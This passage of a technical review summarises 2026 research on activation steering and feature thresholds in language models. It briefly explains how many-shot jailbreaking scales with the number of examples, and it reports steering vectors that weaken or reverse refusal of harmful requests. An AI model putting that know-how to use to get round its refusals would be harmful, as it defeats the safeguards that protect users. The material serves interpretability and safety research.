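| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Differences between unrelated passages | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

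The last column converts the median exponent to a distance. If two pure directions have the same breaking angle, an equal mixture needs a sine that is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, or 41% larger if the thresholds are fully independent. At p = 2.3, both features could move together to 74% of their separate breaking points before the plateau broke, compared with 71% if the model responded only to total size and 100% if the thresholds were independent. The preference for feature directions seems real but small, and a threshold measured for one feature poorly predicts what happens when several change together.

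The contrastive directions give the most convincing result. Differences between unrelated passages are constructed the same way and lack only a common concept, yet their exponent stays close to 2. When the experimenters gradually rotated 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when they changed the layers, the type of text, the threshold or the measure of response, with medians for contrastive directions between 2.11 and 2.50. The MELBO result is weaker evidence, because MELBO already selects unusually sensitive directions, and a mixture of two such peaks would often be less sensitive than either.

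Imperfect estimates of feature directions might have lowered the exponents measured in language models, so the real features could have stronger thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested their method on a two-layer network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from 4,096 to 16,384 known features. Along the true features, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest when the features were most crowded. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. But the toy network uses on-off features and an unusual activation function, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact numbers.

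They also acknowledge that the plateaus could come from learned robustness, or from natural activations lying on a surface, instead of error correction. Even if robustness is the cause, the difference between candidate features and controls shows that the model treats some directions specially. If natural activations lie on a surface, those directions could vary across activation space, whereas feature-by-feature correction requires them to be the same everywhere. The experiment takes the median response over 30 passages before fitting p, so it doesn't show how consistent the directions are across passages.

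A high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature either. In preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that p > 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a feature, so an exponent of 2 or less would cast doubt on a proposed direction.

### Activations built from candidate features

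*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* used two main methods to make synthetic activations, which lacked the plateaus of real ones. The simpler method replaced each active feature of a real activation with another that is active about equally often. The second method also approximately reproduced the angles between the strongest feature and the rest.

In the first experiment, the researchers moved real activations towards different targets in steps of 0.5 and noted where the output changed fastest. On average, this happened after 41.1 steps towards another real activation and 52.5 steps towards a random vector with matching mean and covariance. It happened after 49.6 steps for the simpler synthetic targets and 43.5 for the more careful ones, close to the real value. But much of the difference between the two kinds of synthetic target came from distance. When each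 step covered a fixed percentage of the path, the figures were 57.1 for the simpler targets and 55.7 for the more careful ones, compared with 51.7 for real targets.

The second experiment started from the synthetic activations and moved towards random vectors. Even the careful method's activations had plateaus no more pronounced than those around random vectors. Copying how often features occur and some of the angles between them made a direction influential without making an activation robust.

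This failure doesn't refute superposition, because the method ignored which features tend to occur together and relied on the autoencoder's directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a larger set of directions adds candidates but doesn't show that the model uses them, and that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations even when its assumptions about features are false.

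The GPT-2 researchers also found a problem with KL divergence, a common measure of plateaus. It produced a step-shaped curve even when they changed the activation just before its conversion to logits, with no layers left to create a plateau. A flat stretch that appears only in KL divergence may therefore come from the measure itself. For their main results, they used the distance between final-layer activations instead.

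## Activation steering: how far to push

The distance from an activation to the nearest threshold varies with the prompt, but people who steer a model usually pick one strength in advance and use it for every prompt. Several studies from 2026 measure how behaviour changes as that strength increases. The average response usually follows an S-shaped curve, at least until the text becomes incoherent. Researchers disagree about what inside the model produces this curve.

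### The procedure and its hidden assumption

Steering starts from two sets of texts, such as 500 that express joy and 500 that do not.

1. Run the model on both sets and save the activations at one layer, usually near the middle.
2. Average the activations in each set to get μ₊ (with the concept) and μ₋ (without it).
3. Subtract the averages to get the steering vector, v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. While the model processes a new prompt, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv.

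The number α is the steering strength. At α = 1, the push equals the average difference between the two sets. The same number can mean very different things elsewhere, because activations differ in length between layers and models. A single fixed α would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out. That paper therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

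h → h + α‖h‖v̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. If v̂ is perpendicular to h, the same strength then turns the activation by the same angle at every layer, but equal turns need not have equal effects on behaviour.

Someone who chooses α from a few trials is assuming that the effect grows in proportion to α. Suppose α = 2 raises the chance of a joyful reply from 10% to 20%. The chance would then be 30% at α = 4 and an impossible 110% at α = 20, so the assumption can hold for probabilities only over a limited range of α. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they could in principle keep rising linearly.

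### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive exactly how an idealized language model responds to steering. Its vocabulary is divided into concepts of equal size that share no tokens. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and every token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The model has no layers and simply stores one vector for each context, which it multiplies by a matrix to get the logits. It is trained perfectly, so its probabilities match those in the training data.

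In this model, steering reweights the token probabilities:

p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens).

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z in the contexts with the concept, minus its average in the contexts without it. Tokens of the target concept have a positive M, and all other tokens have an M of zero or less. The slope of each token's probability is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − M̄(α)),

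where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising and eventually overtakes almost every token. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then fall. Only those with the highest M rise throughout.

This example shows the pattern in a four-word vocabulary, using invented starting probabilities and values of M. The target concept is joy, which includes "ecstatic" and "happy".

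| Strength α | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | "happy" (M = 2) | "fine" (M = 0) | "bad" (M = −1) | Both joy words | Log-odds of joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 77.9% | 2.1% | −3.8 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 22.6% | 30.6% | 43.8% | 25.7% | −1.1 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 60.6% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 83.0% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 49.4% | 49.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 26.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 6.9 |

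The probability of "fine" peaks near α = 1, and that of "happy" peaks somewhat above α = 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words outside the target concept always peak before words inside it. This leaves a useful range of strengths where the concept dominates but the model can still produce any of several words. The peaks also depend on the starting probabilities, so the best strength differs between prompts even in this idealized model.

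The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, while its log-odds in the table rise almost linearly, by 2.6 to 2.8 per unit of strength. In general, the slope of the log-odds is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, so it can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest M, which is 4 here. The log-odds therefore grow at most linearly, which rules out hidden cliffs in the idealized model. However, that model has no layers after the push in which a plateau could form.

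The theory also gives the cost of steering. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For small strengths, it increases by about

½α² × (the average variance of M(z) over the model's predictions).

The model already predicts its training data as well as possible, so a small push in either direction makes its predictions worse. The damage therefore has no term proportional to the steering strength α, and doubling a small α quadruples the damage.

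Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in real transformers, as the steering strength α becomes extreme, the logits approach a fixed set of values that depends on v but not on the prompt, and the cross-entropy stops rising. Each later layer normalizes its input, so its output stays within a limited range while αv keeps growing, until αv outweighs everything else in the residual stream.

### The curve in real language models

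Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. At each strength, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

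The predictions for single tokens and cross-entropy matched the results well. As steering strength increased, most tracked tokens rose and then fell in probability, while a few came to dominate. When steering toward joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter". Cross-entropy was lowest near zero strength in every model and levelled off at large strengths.

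The S-shaped curve for concepts was less consistent. It appeared in most cases, but was less clean for difficult concepts such as lying and for steering in early layers. At some steering strengths, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated. In one case, the presence of "evil" in text from Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and giving it stricter instructions removed much of the early rise.

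The usual instructions to the judge were also lenient, since one related word was enough even if the text made no sense. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scores trait expression, coherence and relevance. As the coefficient increased from 1 to 20, trait expression peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Both results can hold if strongly steered text keeps the concept's vocabulary but stops making sense. The curve with a peak is the better guide for someone who needs usable text.

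Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The first step finds the largest strength at which the output is still sound. The second looks below that value for the strength that best expresses the concept while keeping cross-entropy under a set limit. This makes the search shorter, though some searching is still needed.

### Steering as a shift in prior belief

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour much as steering does. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both with one equation. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should act out a certain persona or that it should not. The log-odds of the persona are then

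log-odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio of the examples

= b + γN^s with N examples and no steering

= aα + b + γN^s with steering.

The first line is Bayes' rule. In the second line, b is the model's initial leaning, and γ and s describe how evidence accumulates. The exponent s is below 1 because each further example adds less evidence, as earlier experiments found. The third line assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the activation at the steered layer. Adding αv to the activation then adds aα to the log-odds, whatever the prompt.

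The behaviour's probability is the logistic function of this sum, so it passes 50% where the sum crosses zero. With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and s = ½, the equation gives these probabilities:

| Examples in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Raising α from 0 to 1 adds less than 2 percentage points when the prompt contains no examples and 38 points when it contains 16. The switch looks sudden, but each unit of strength always adds 2 to the log-odds. The equation also gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

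N* = (−(aα + b)/γ)^(1/s).

Here the number of examples needed is 36 without steering, 16 at α = 1 and 64 at α = −1. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a long prompt with examples of harmful behaviour. Steering against the behaviour raises the number of examples needed but doesn't make the model immune.

The main experiments used five personas that models normally avoid, such as manipulative or callous ones. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The prompt also included up to 128 earlier exchanges that answered similar questions in character. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so always answering "Yes" would match the persona only half the time. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at 33 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths.

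They fitted the equation's four constants to average behaviour at some strengths, then used the equation to predict behaviour at the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on the held-out data was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. It was also 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. Predictions of N* were slightly less accurate in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.91. For traits that the model already tends to show, the correlation for probabilities was 0.87.

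Most of the held-out strengths lay between fitted ones, so these figures mainly show that the equation interpolates well. It fails at larger strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped response held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Well beyond those limits, the probability of the in-character answer moved towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt, so stronger steering can undo a nearly complete effect. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and that it had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct.

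### Steering as a move between basins

Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering works by moving an activation out of one basin, a region whose activations later layers draw together, and into another. On this view, a push that is too small leaves the activation in its original basin, and one that is too large can overshoot the target.

They first tested this on refusals by Llama 3 8B Instruct, taking the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", many of its activations lay in one basin, and a shallower refusal basin lay further along the refusal direction. When it refused a harmful request, its activations mostly lay in the refusal basin. The researchers then asked the harmless question again and moved only the first activation of the response into the refusal basin. The model refused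 to answer, and later activations tended to lie in that basin without any further push.

This shows that one well-placed push can be enough, but it is weak evidence that basins are the cause. Once a response begins like a refusal, the words already written make it likely to continue as one. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found similar persistence without choosing the strength by basin. Across four models and five tasks, steering for a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes only at that token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to general abilities. They show that a stronger push at one position can sometimes replace weaker pushes at several, so a strength means little without the number of tokens it is applied to.

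The language experiment is more informative because it measures the next token directly. Finlayson and colleagues averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 16 over English and Chinese Wikipedia documents and used the difference to steer English text towards Chinese. They chose the strength in four ways:

- The untuned version adds the full difference between the two averages.
- The tuned version uses the one strength that worked best on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia.
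- The adaptive version chooses a strength for each token. It measures how fast the output of layers 16 to 19 moves as the activation turns in the steering direction, and stops at the slowest point of the next basin, up to a maximum strength. If there is a second basin only in the opposite direction, it doesn't steer, because the token is often already Chinese. If it finds no second basin at all, which happens for fewer than 0.5% of tokens, it uses the tuned strength.
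- The oracle tries different strengths for each token and keeps the one that works best. It is a benchmark for comparison, not a usable method.

The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either language.

| Choice of strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, other web text |
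|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

On web text outside the tuning data, a single tuned strength cut non-Chinese outputs from 18.74% to 8.18%. Choosing the strength for each token brought a smaller improvement, to 6.61%, which closed 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle, compared with 9% on Wikipedia. The tuned strength worked better on the web text than on Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't show that fixed strengths fail on new kinds of text. Changing the strength can't fix some failures, mainly those where the model is in the middle of an English word.

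### Steep probabilities or a change of region?

The two accounts predict similar probabilities. The table compares two invented responses to a push x. In one, the log-odds rise in a straight line, 20(x − 1), as on the worked curve. In the other, they follow 4·tanh(10(x − 1)), staying near −4 before rising quickly and levelling off near 4.

| Push x | Log-odds, straight line | Log-odds, change of region | Probability, straight line | Probability, change of region |
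|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −4.0 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | −4 | −3.9 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 4 | 3.9 | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| 2.0 | 20 | 4.0 | 100.0% | 98.2% |

At these five points, the probabilities differ by at most 2 percentage points, but the log-odds differ by up to 16. So a close fit to the probabilities is poor evidence that the log-odds follow a straight line.

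Averaging over prompts with different thresholds makes sudden switches even harder to distinguish from gradual change. If the thresholds are logistically distributed, the share of prompts that have switched follows exactly the same curve as the probability of the behaviour in identical prompts whose log-odds rise linearly. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages and note that it describes these better than the raw data. Their correlation of 0.98 therefore supports using the equation to predict average behaviour, but it is little evidence of what happens on a single prompt.

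The evidence that the regions are real comes from inside the model. When Finlayson and colleagues moved individual activations from the English basin to the Chinese one, the output of layer 19 changed fastest at the barrier between them, and the language of the predicted token matched the basin. A steep probability curve at the final step can't explain a change in speed at layer 19. But the improvement from adaptive steering doesn't prove that basins cause the switch. Tokens start at different log-odds, so choosing a steering strength for each one could help even if every response were linear. Finlayson and colleagues did not compare their method with a rule that adjusts only for the starting log-odds.

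The log-odds account has so far better predicted average behaviour at moderate steering strengths. The internal measurements are evidence for a real change of region, at least for switching languages. The experiments cover different behaviours, so each account may be right in the cases where it was tested.

One could distinguish the two accounts by steering a single prompt in very small steps and recording the log-odds of two possible next tokens. A constant slope would favour the log-odds account. A flat stretch, a steep rise and another flat stretch would favour a change of region, especially if the rise coincided with the barrier measured inside the model. The first flat stretch would be stronger evidence than the second, because normalization alone can make the response level off at large steering strengths.

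Adding examples to the prompt would be a second test. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, examples raise the log-odds by the same amount at every steering strength. If examples instead only brought the activation closer to a boundary, they would move the steep part of the curve but leave the flat parts at the same height. Freezing the later MLPs removed the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, so another test would be to check whether it also removes the steep rise.

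### Choosing a strength for each input

Several methods already adjust the strength without measuring basins. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a rule based on a linear probe, whose score g(h) gives the log-odds that a concept is present. To bring the probe's probability up to a target p₀, the smallest sufficient push is

α = max(0, (log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − g(h)) / ‖w‖),

where w is the probe's weight vector and the steering direction is w scaled to length 1. For a target of 95%, the required score is 2.94. If ‖w‖ = 2, an activation that scores −3.06 needs a push of 3, and one that scores 3.5 needs none.

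The formula is exact for the probe, whose score is linear by design. It is right for the model only if the model's behaviour follows the probe's score, and a later layer could still return the activation to its original basin. The formula would still be a good comparison for Finlayson and colleagues' method, because it corrects for the starting point and ignores basins.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes related rules. CAST steers only when the activation is similar enough to a reference direction. MERA pushes in proportion to the distance from a classifier's boundary. Both avoid steering when the model already behaves as intended, whereas a uniform push changes those activations for no benefit. *Curveball Steering* (2026) pushes along a curved path instead of a straight one, which works best where natural activations lie on a strongly curved surface.

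Another option is to check the steered output before accepting it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, do this for a different intervention, which increases attention to the user's instructions. For every token, they compare the model's predictions with and without steering. They accept the steered prediction only if its top token had, in the unsteered prediction, at least a set fraction of the probability of the unsteered top token. Otherwise they halve the number of steered layers and try again. If no version passes, they keep the unsteered prediction.

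This check protected the model's other abilities. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, SpotLight, a method without the check, followed the format 98.8% of the time but solved only 38.0% of the problems. Kang and Kim's method followed the format 99.1% of the time and solved 86.9%, compared with 79.2% and 82.7% for the unsteered model. The check slowed generation by about 16%. It also limits what steering can achieve, because if a model is about to comply with a dangerous request and gives refusal almost no probability, the check would reject the push needed to make it refuse.

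### What a fixed strength gives up

Steering strength alone doesn't predict the effect of steering, which also depends on how close the model already is to switching its output on each input. Averages over a test set hide this variation. Braun summarizes each behaviour by the slope of a line fitted to the difference between two answers' logits. The slope describes a typical response, but steering can have no effect or the opposite effect on particular prompts.

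Results at one steering strength don't reliably predict results at a higher one. Tests at low strengths can miss the switch at higher strengths, as on the worked curve, and tests near the top of the curve don't reveal the collapse beyond it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports such a collapse in OLMo-2-7B when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The measured effect was 0.995 at a strength of 30, on a scale where 1 is complete, but fell to −0.005 at 43 because the output had become incoherent.

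A steering strength chosen in one context may also be wrong in another. Pinto measured whole response curves for models in ordinary chat and as agents, and compared the strengths that produced half the full effect. In five of the six cases that met the study's quality criteria, this strength clearly differed between the two contexts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in agent use. For Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 2,320 to 1,434, and for steering that stops Qwen2.5-7B from refusing, it fell from 17.0 to 6.2. Someone who tuned that last vector to half its full effect in chat, then used the same strength for the agent, would be applying 2.7 times the agent's half-effect strength.

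The curves fitted to chat and agent use levelled off at nearly the same value, but Pinto does not conclude that steering can achieve the same maximum effect in both. In the main analysis of five cases, shifting a curve along the strength axis explained the difference between the curves better than changing its height. Comparing effects at a single strength can't distinguish a shift from a change in height. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength but only 0.84 times at another. Pinto also tried to predict the shift without measuring the second curve, but the predictor failed on new cases. For now, the only reliable way to choose a strength for a new setting is to measure the response there.

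## Activation steering: which direction to push

Choosing the right strength for each input doesn't help if the steering vector points the wrong way. Using one vector for every prompt assumes that a direction has the same meaning everywhere in activation space. Where that assumption fails, the vector may not work on a particular input, may suppress the behaviour it was meant to promote, or may affect other concepts. All three problems occur in practice, but their cause is less clear, because a badly estimated direction and a curved representation produce many of the same symptoms.

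### Inputs on which steering backfires

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual inputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that this happened for 30% to 50% of inputs in that work. The average effect can be positive even when many inputs are pushed the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of a behaviour by 1 on average, and its effects on different inputs follow a bell curve. It then pushes 16% of inputs the wrong way if the standard deviation is 1, and 31% if it is 2.

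Braun looked for the cause in the examples used to make steering vectors. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun took 250 questions and recorded activations at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the average of the 250 differences between these paired activations. Braun then measured how much the vector shifted the gap between the two answers' logits on 500 other questions.

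Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. For the least steerable behaviours, the differences were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the steering vector. Averaging hides this disagreement, because a steering vector can be quite stable across sets of examples and still align poorly with almost all of the differences it averages. If 250 differences each have length 1 and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.04, their average has length 0.21 and a cosine similarity of 0.21 with each of them. Yet the average of a second such set of 250 would have a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the first.

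Success also depended on how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋)),

which divides the distance between the two averages by the typical spread around them. A higher d′ went with larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

Braun also built vectors from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the format, and a behaviour may have several usable directions.

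In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures. Across these behaviours, separation had almost no correlation (−0.045) with the steered responses' trait scores.

The two studies may disagree because Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the spread. Suppose that for each of two behaviours the averages are 10 units apart, but the spread is 2 for the first and 20 for the second. Dividing separation by spread gives d′ values of 5 and 0.5. A boundary halfway between the averages would misclassify about 0.6% of activations for the first behaviour and 40% for the second.

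This may not be the full explanation, since Braun's more steerable behaviours also tended to have larger differences before any division. Bas and Novak describe their separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear what they correlated. Their outcome was the trait score of the steered text, not the change that steering caused, so a behaviour the model already shows can score highly even if the vector has no effect. Their result is a good reason not to judge a vector by the distance between its two averages, but it doesn't refute Braun's result.

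The effectiveness of steering depended more clearly on the type of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but 51.4 on public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't add the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

### The steering Hessian

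Azizi and colleagues propose that steering vectors fail because a small part of them lies along directions to which the model's output is extremely sensitive. They choose a first token y that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "I" for a reply beginning "I can't help with that", and define the loss

L(v) = average over prompts of −log p(y | prompt, with h + αv in place of h).

The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector v. It can be written as

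H = α² · average over prompts of [JᵀSJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ)∇²zⱼ],

where ℓ is the loss on one prompt, z is the vector of logits, J is the Jacobian from the steered activation to the logits, and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ for next-token probabilities p. For a small push u, uᵀJᵀSJu is the variance of the logit changes that u causes, with each token weighted by its probability. The first term is therefore large when a push favours some plausible next tokens over others. The second term comes from curvature in the later layers, and Azizi and colleagues expect it to be smaller.

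The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along its eigenvector. The researchers call the 15 directions with the largest absolute eigenvalues "sharp" and those with the smallest "flat". They calculated H for 36 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three layers in each, and four behaviours: positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions, answering provocation respectfully and refusing harmful requests. The condition number, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the smallest, ranged from 50 to 3,727.

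These numbers show that sensitivity is very uneven, but their exact values depend on the calculation. The method estimates only 40 of the full matrix's roughly 4,000 eigenvalues. In one test, increasing the number of iterations from 20 to 80 raised the condition number from 766 to 1,488 because the longer calculation found smaller eigenvalues.

A sharp direction can still be predictable. On the worked curve, the second derivative of −log p is 400p(1 − p), which is 100 at the switch and less than a millionth at the starting point, but the log-odds are exactly linear along the whole path. High curvature of the loss can therefore simply mean that the model is sensitive to steering and p is near 1/2.

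### Does sharpness explain reversal?

Azizi and colleagues tested the sharp directions by keeping only the part of each steering vector that lies along them and rescaling it. They report that steering with this part reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs. They attribute this to J varying erratically between inputs, which makes the effects of a push along a sharp direction unpredictable.

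The highest rates don't fit this explanation. If the sign of the effect varied at random, about half the inputs would move the wrong way, but in 11 of the 36 conditions the reported rate was at least 97%. That would mean the push was consistently in the wrong direction. Curvature can't explain the sign either, because uᵀHu is the same for u and −u. And because H is an average over prompts, it can't show how much J differs between them. Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians and found partial agreement between prompts, at least within single layers.

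The measure of reversal is also flawed because it counts every input on which the target token ends up less likely than a chosen opposite token, even if it was already less likely before steering. For example, if a vector raises the target's probability from 1% to 5% while the opposite token stays at 10%, the vector has helped, but the measure still counts a reversal.

Random directions scored 60% to 86% in most conditions, and the sharp directions scored no higher than 86% in 19 of the 36 conditions. Even the flat directions, at their best layer, scored 50% or more in 6 of 12 combinations of model and behaviour. By the token measure, steering along the sharp directions reversed refusal on almost every input in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But in full responses to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the same kind of steering made the two models refuse 95% to 97% of the time.

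Removing the sharp part from the steering vector gave much stronger results. The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, though 15 random directions would contain just 0.4% on average. The vector without it outperformed the full one in all 25 tests on generated text, which covered sentiment, misconceptions and refusal. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests, with ranges covering several layers.

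| Model and scoring | No steering | Full vector | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, keywords | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, keywords | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral-7B, one layer, AI judge | 52% | 68% | 88% |

In the first two models, a vector made to increase refusal reduced it. Reversing the vector did not fully solve the problem. At layer 10 of Qwen, the refusal rate was 44% with the full vector, 68% with the reversed vector and 98% with the vector without its sharp part. Whether the full vector raised or lowered refusal seemed to depend on the request and the strength. At this layer, it lowered refusals of harmful requests at a strength of 5, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 16% at a strength of 1.

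These results support removing the sharp part, but they don't establish why it works. Each vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, whereas most of Braun's needed about 100 to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a vector built from 500. Some of what the procedure removes could be sampling noise, which more examples would also reduce. For misconceptions in Llama, the best version undid the vector's harm but only matched the unsteered model's honesty score of about 0.765. Removing 25 directions instead of 5 lowered the score to 0.698, below that of the full vector. The researchers also calculated H at a strength of 1 but generated text at strengths of 3 and 5, where a local approximation may no longer hold.

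They also claim that the sharp part accounts for almost all of the full vector's effect on Llama's next-token probabilities, since both produced a KL divergence of about 19 nats. But the sharp part had 16% of the full vector's length (2.6% of its squared length), so rescaling it to the same length makes it about six times as long. Removing the sharp part from the full vector is a fairer test, and this reduced the divergence by a factor of three to four.

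### Pushing activations off their natural surface

Another explanation is that a straight push moves activations away from the surface where natural ones lie, and that later layers process these unfamiliar activations badly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) express this idea in equations in *Why Steering Works*. They assume that each layer has such a surface, that stronger steering moves activations farther from it, and that an activation's "validity" falls with this distance. Validity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well later layers can use the activation.

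For a steering strength m, they model the average validity as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p),

with separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths. The log-odds of the target behaviour are then (am + c)D(m) + b, and the log-odds of a usable answer are c′D(m) + b′. This example uses invented values: m₀ = 0, L = 25, p = 1, a = 2, c′ = 3 and zero for the other constants.

| Strength m | Validity D | Log-odds of the behaviour | Log-odds of a usable answer |
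|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The behaviour responds almost linearly at first, peaks and then weakens, while the answer's usability falls throughout.

Xu and colleagues measured the two log-odds at many steering strengths in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but not the distance to any surface. The equations fitted well, with an R² above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect fit. The curve for the behaviour has nine adjustable constants, so it could fit many smooth responses whatever their cause. The fit also allows validity to peak at a nonzero strength, although the assumption is that stronger steering always lowers it. The levelling-off at extreme strengths could come from normalization alone.

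Their measure of usability is also narrow, because it is the total probability of only two reference answers, one with the behaviour and one without. If steering led the model to write a different but equally sensible answer, measured usability would fall. A direct test would measure how far steered activations are from natural ones and check whether this distance predicts damage among pushes of equal length.

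### Curved paths and better straight ones

If natural activations lie on a curved surface, steering could follow the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that this works for ordered concepts such as the days of the week. *Curveball Steering* extends the idea to behaviours that have no obvious order:

1. Collect activations with and without the behaviour, and compare each pair of activations x and y with the function (x·y + γ)^p, where p is 2 or 3.
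2. Use these comparisons to give each activation a short list of coordinates. The method, called kernel principal component analysis, lets the coordinates depend on products of the activation's entries as well as on the entries themselves.
3. Find the straight direction between the two groups' averages in the new coordinates.
4. For each new token, convert the activation to these coordinates, move it along that direction, and convert it back approximately.
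5. Add back whatever part of the original activation the coordinates did not capture.

A straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved path in activation space, so the path's direction and length depend on the starting point. The table compares this method with a straight difference-of-means vector in two small models. The numbers are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing the matching answer for the first four behaviours, and increases in a judge's score out of 100 for free text for the others.

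| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
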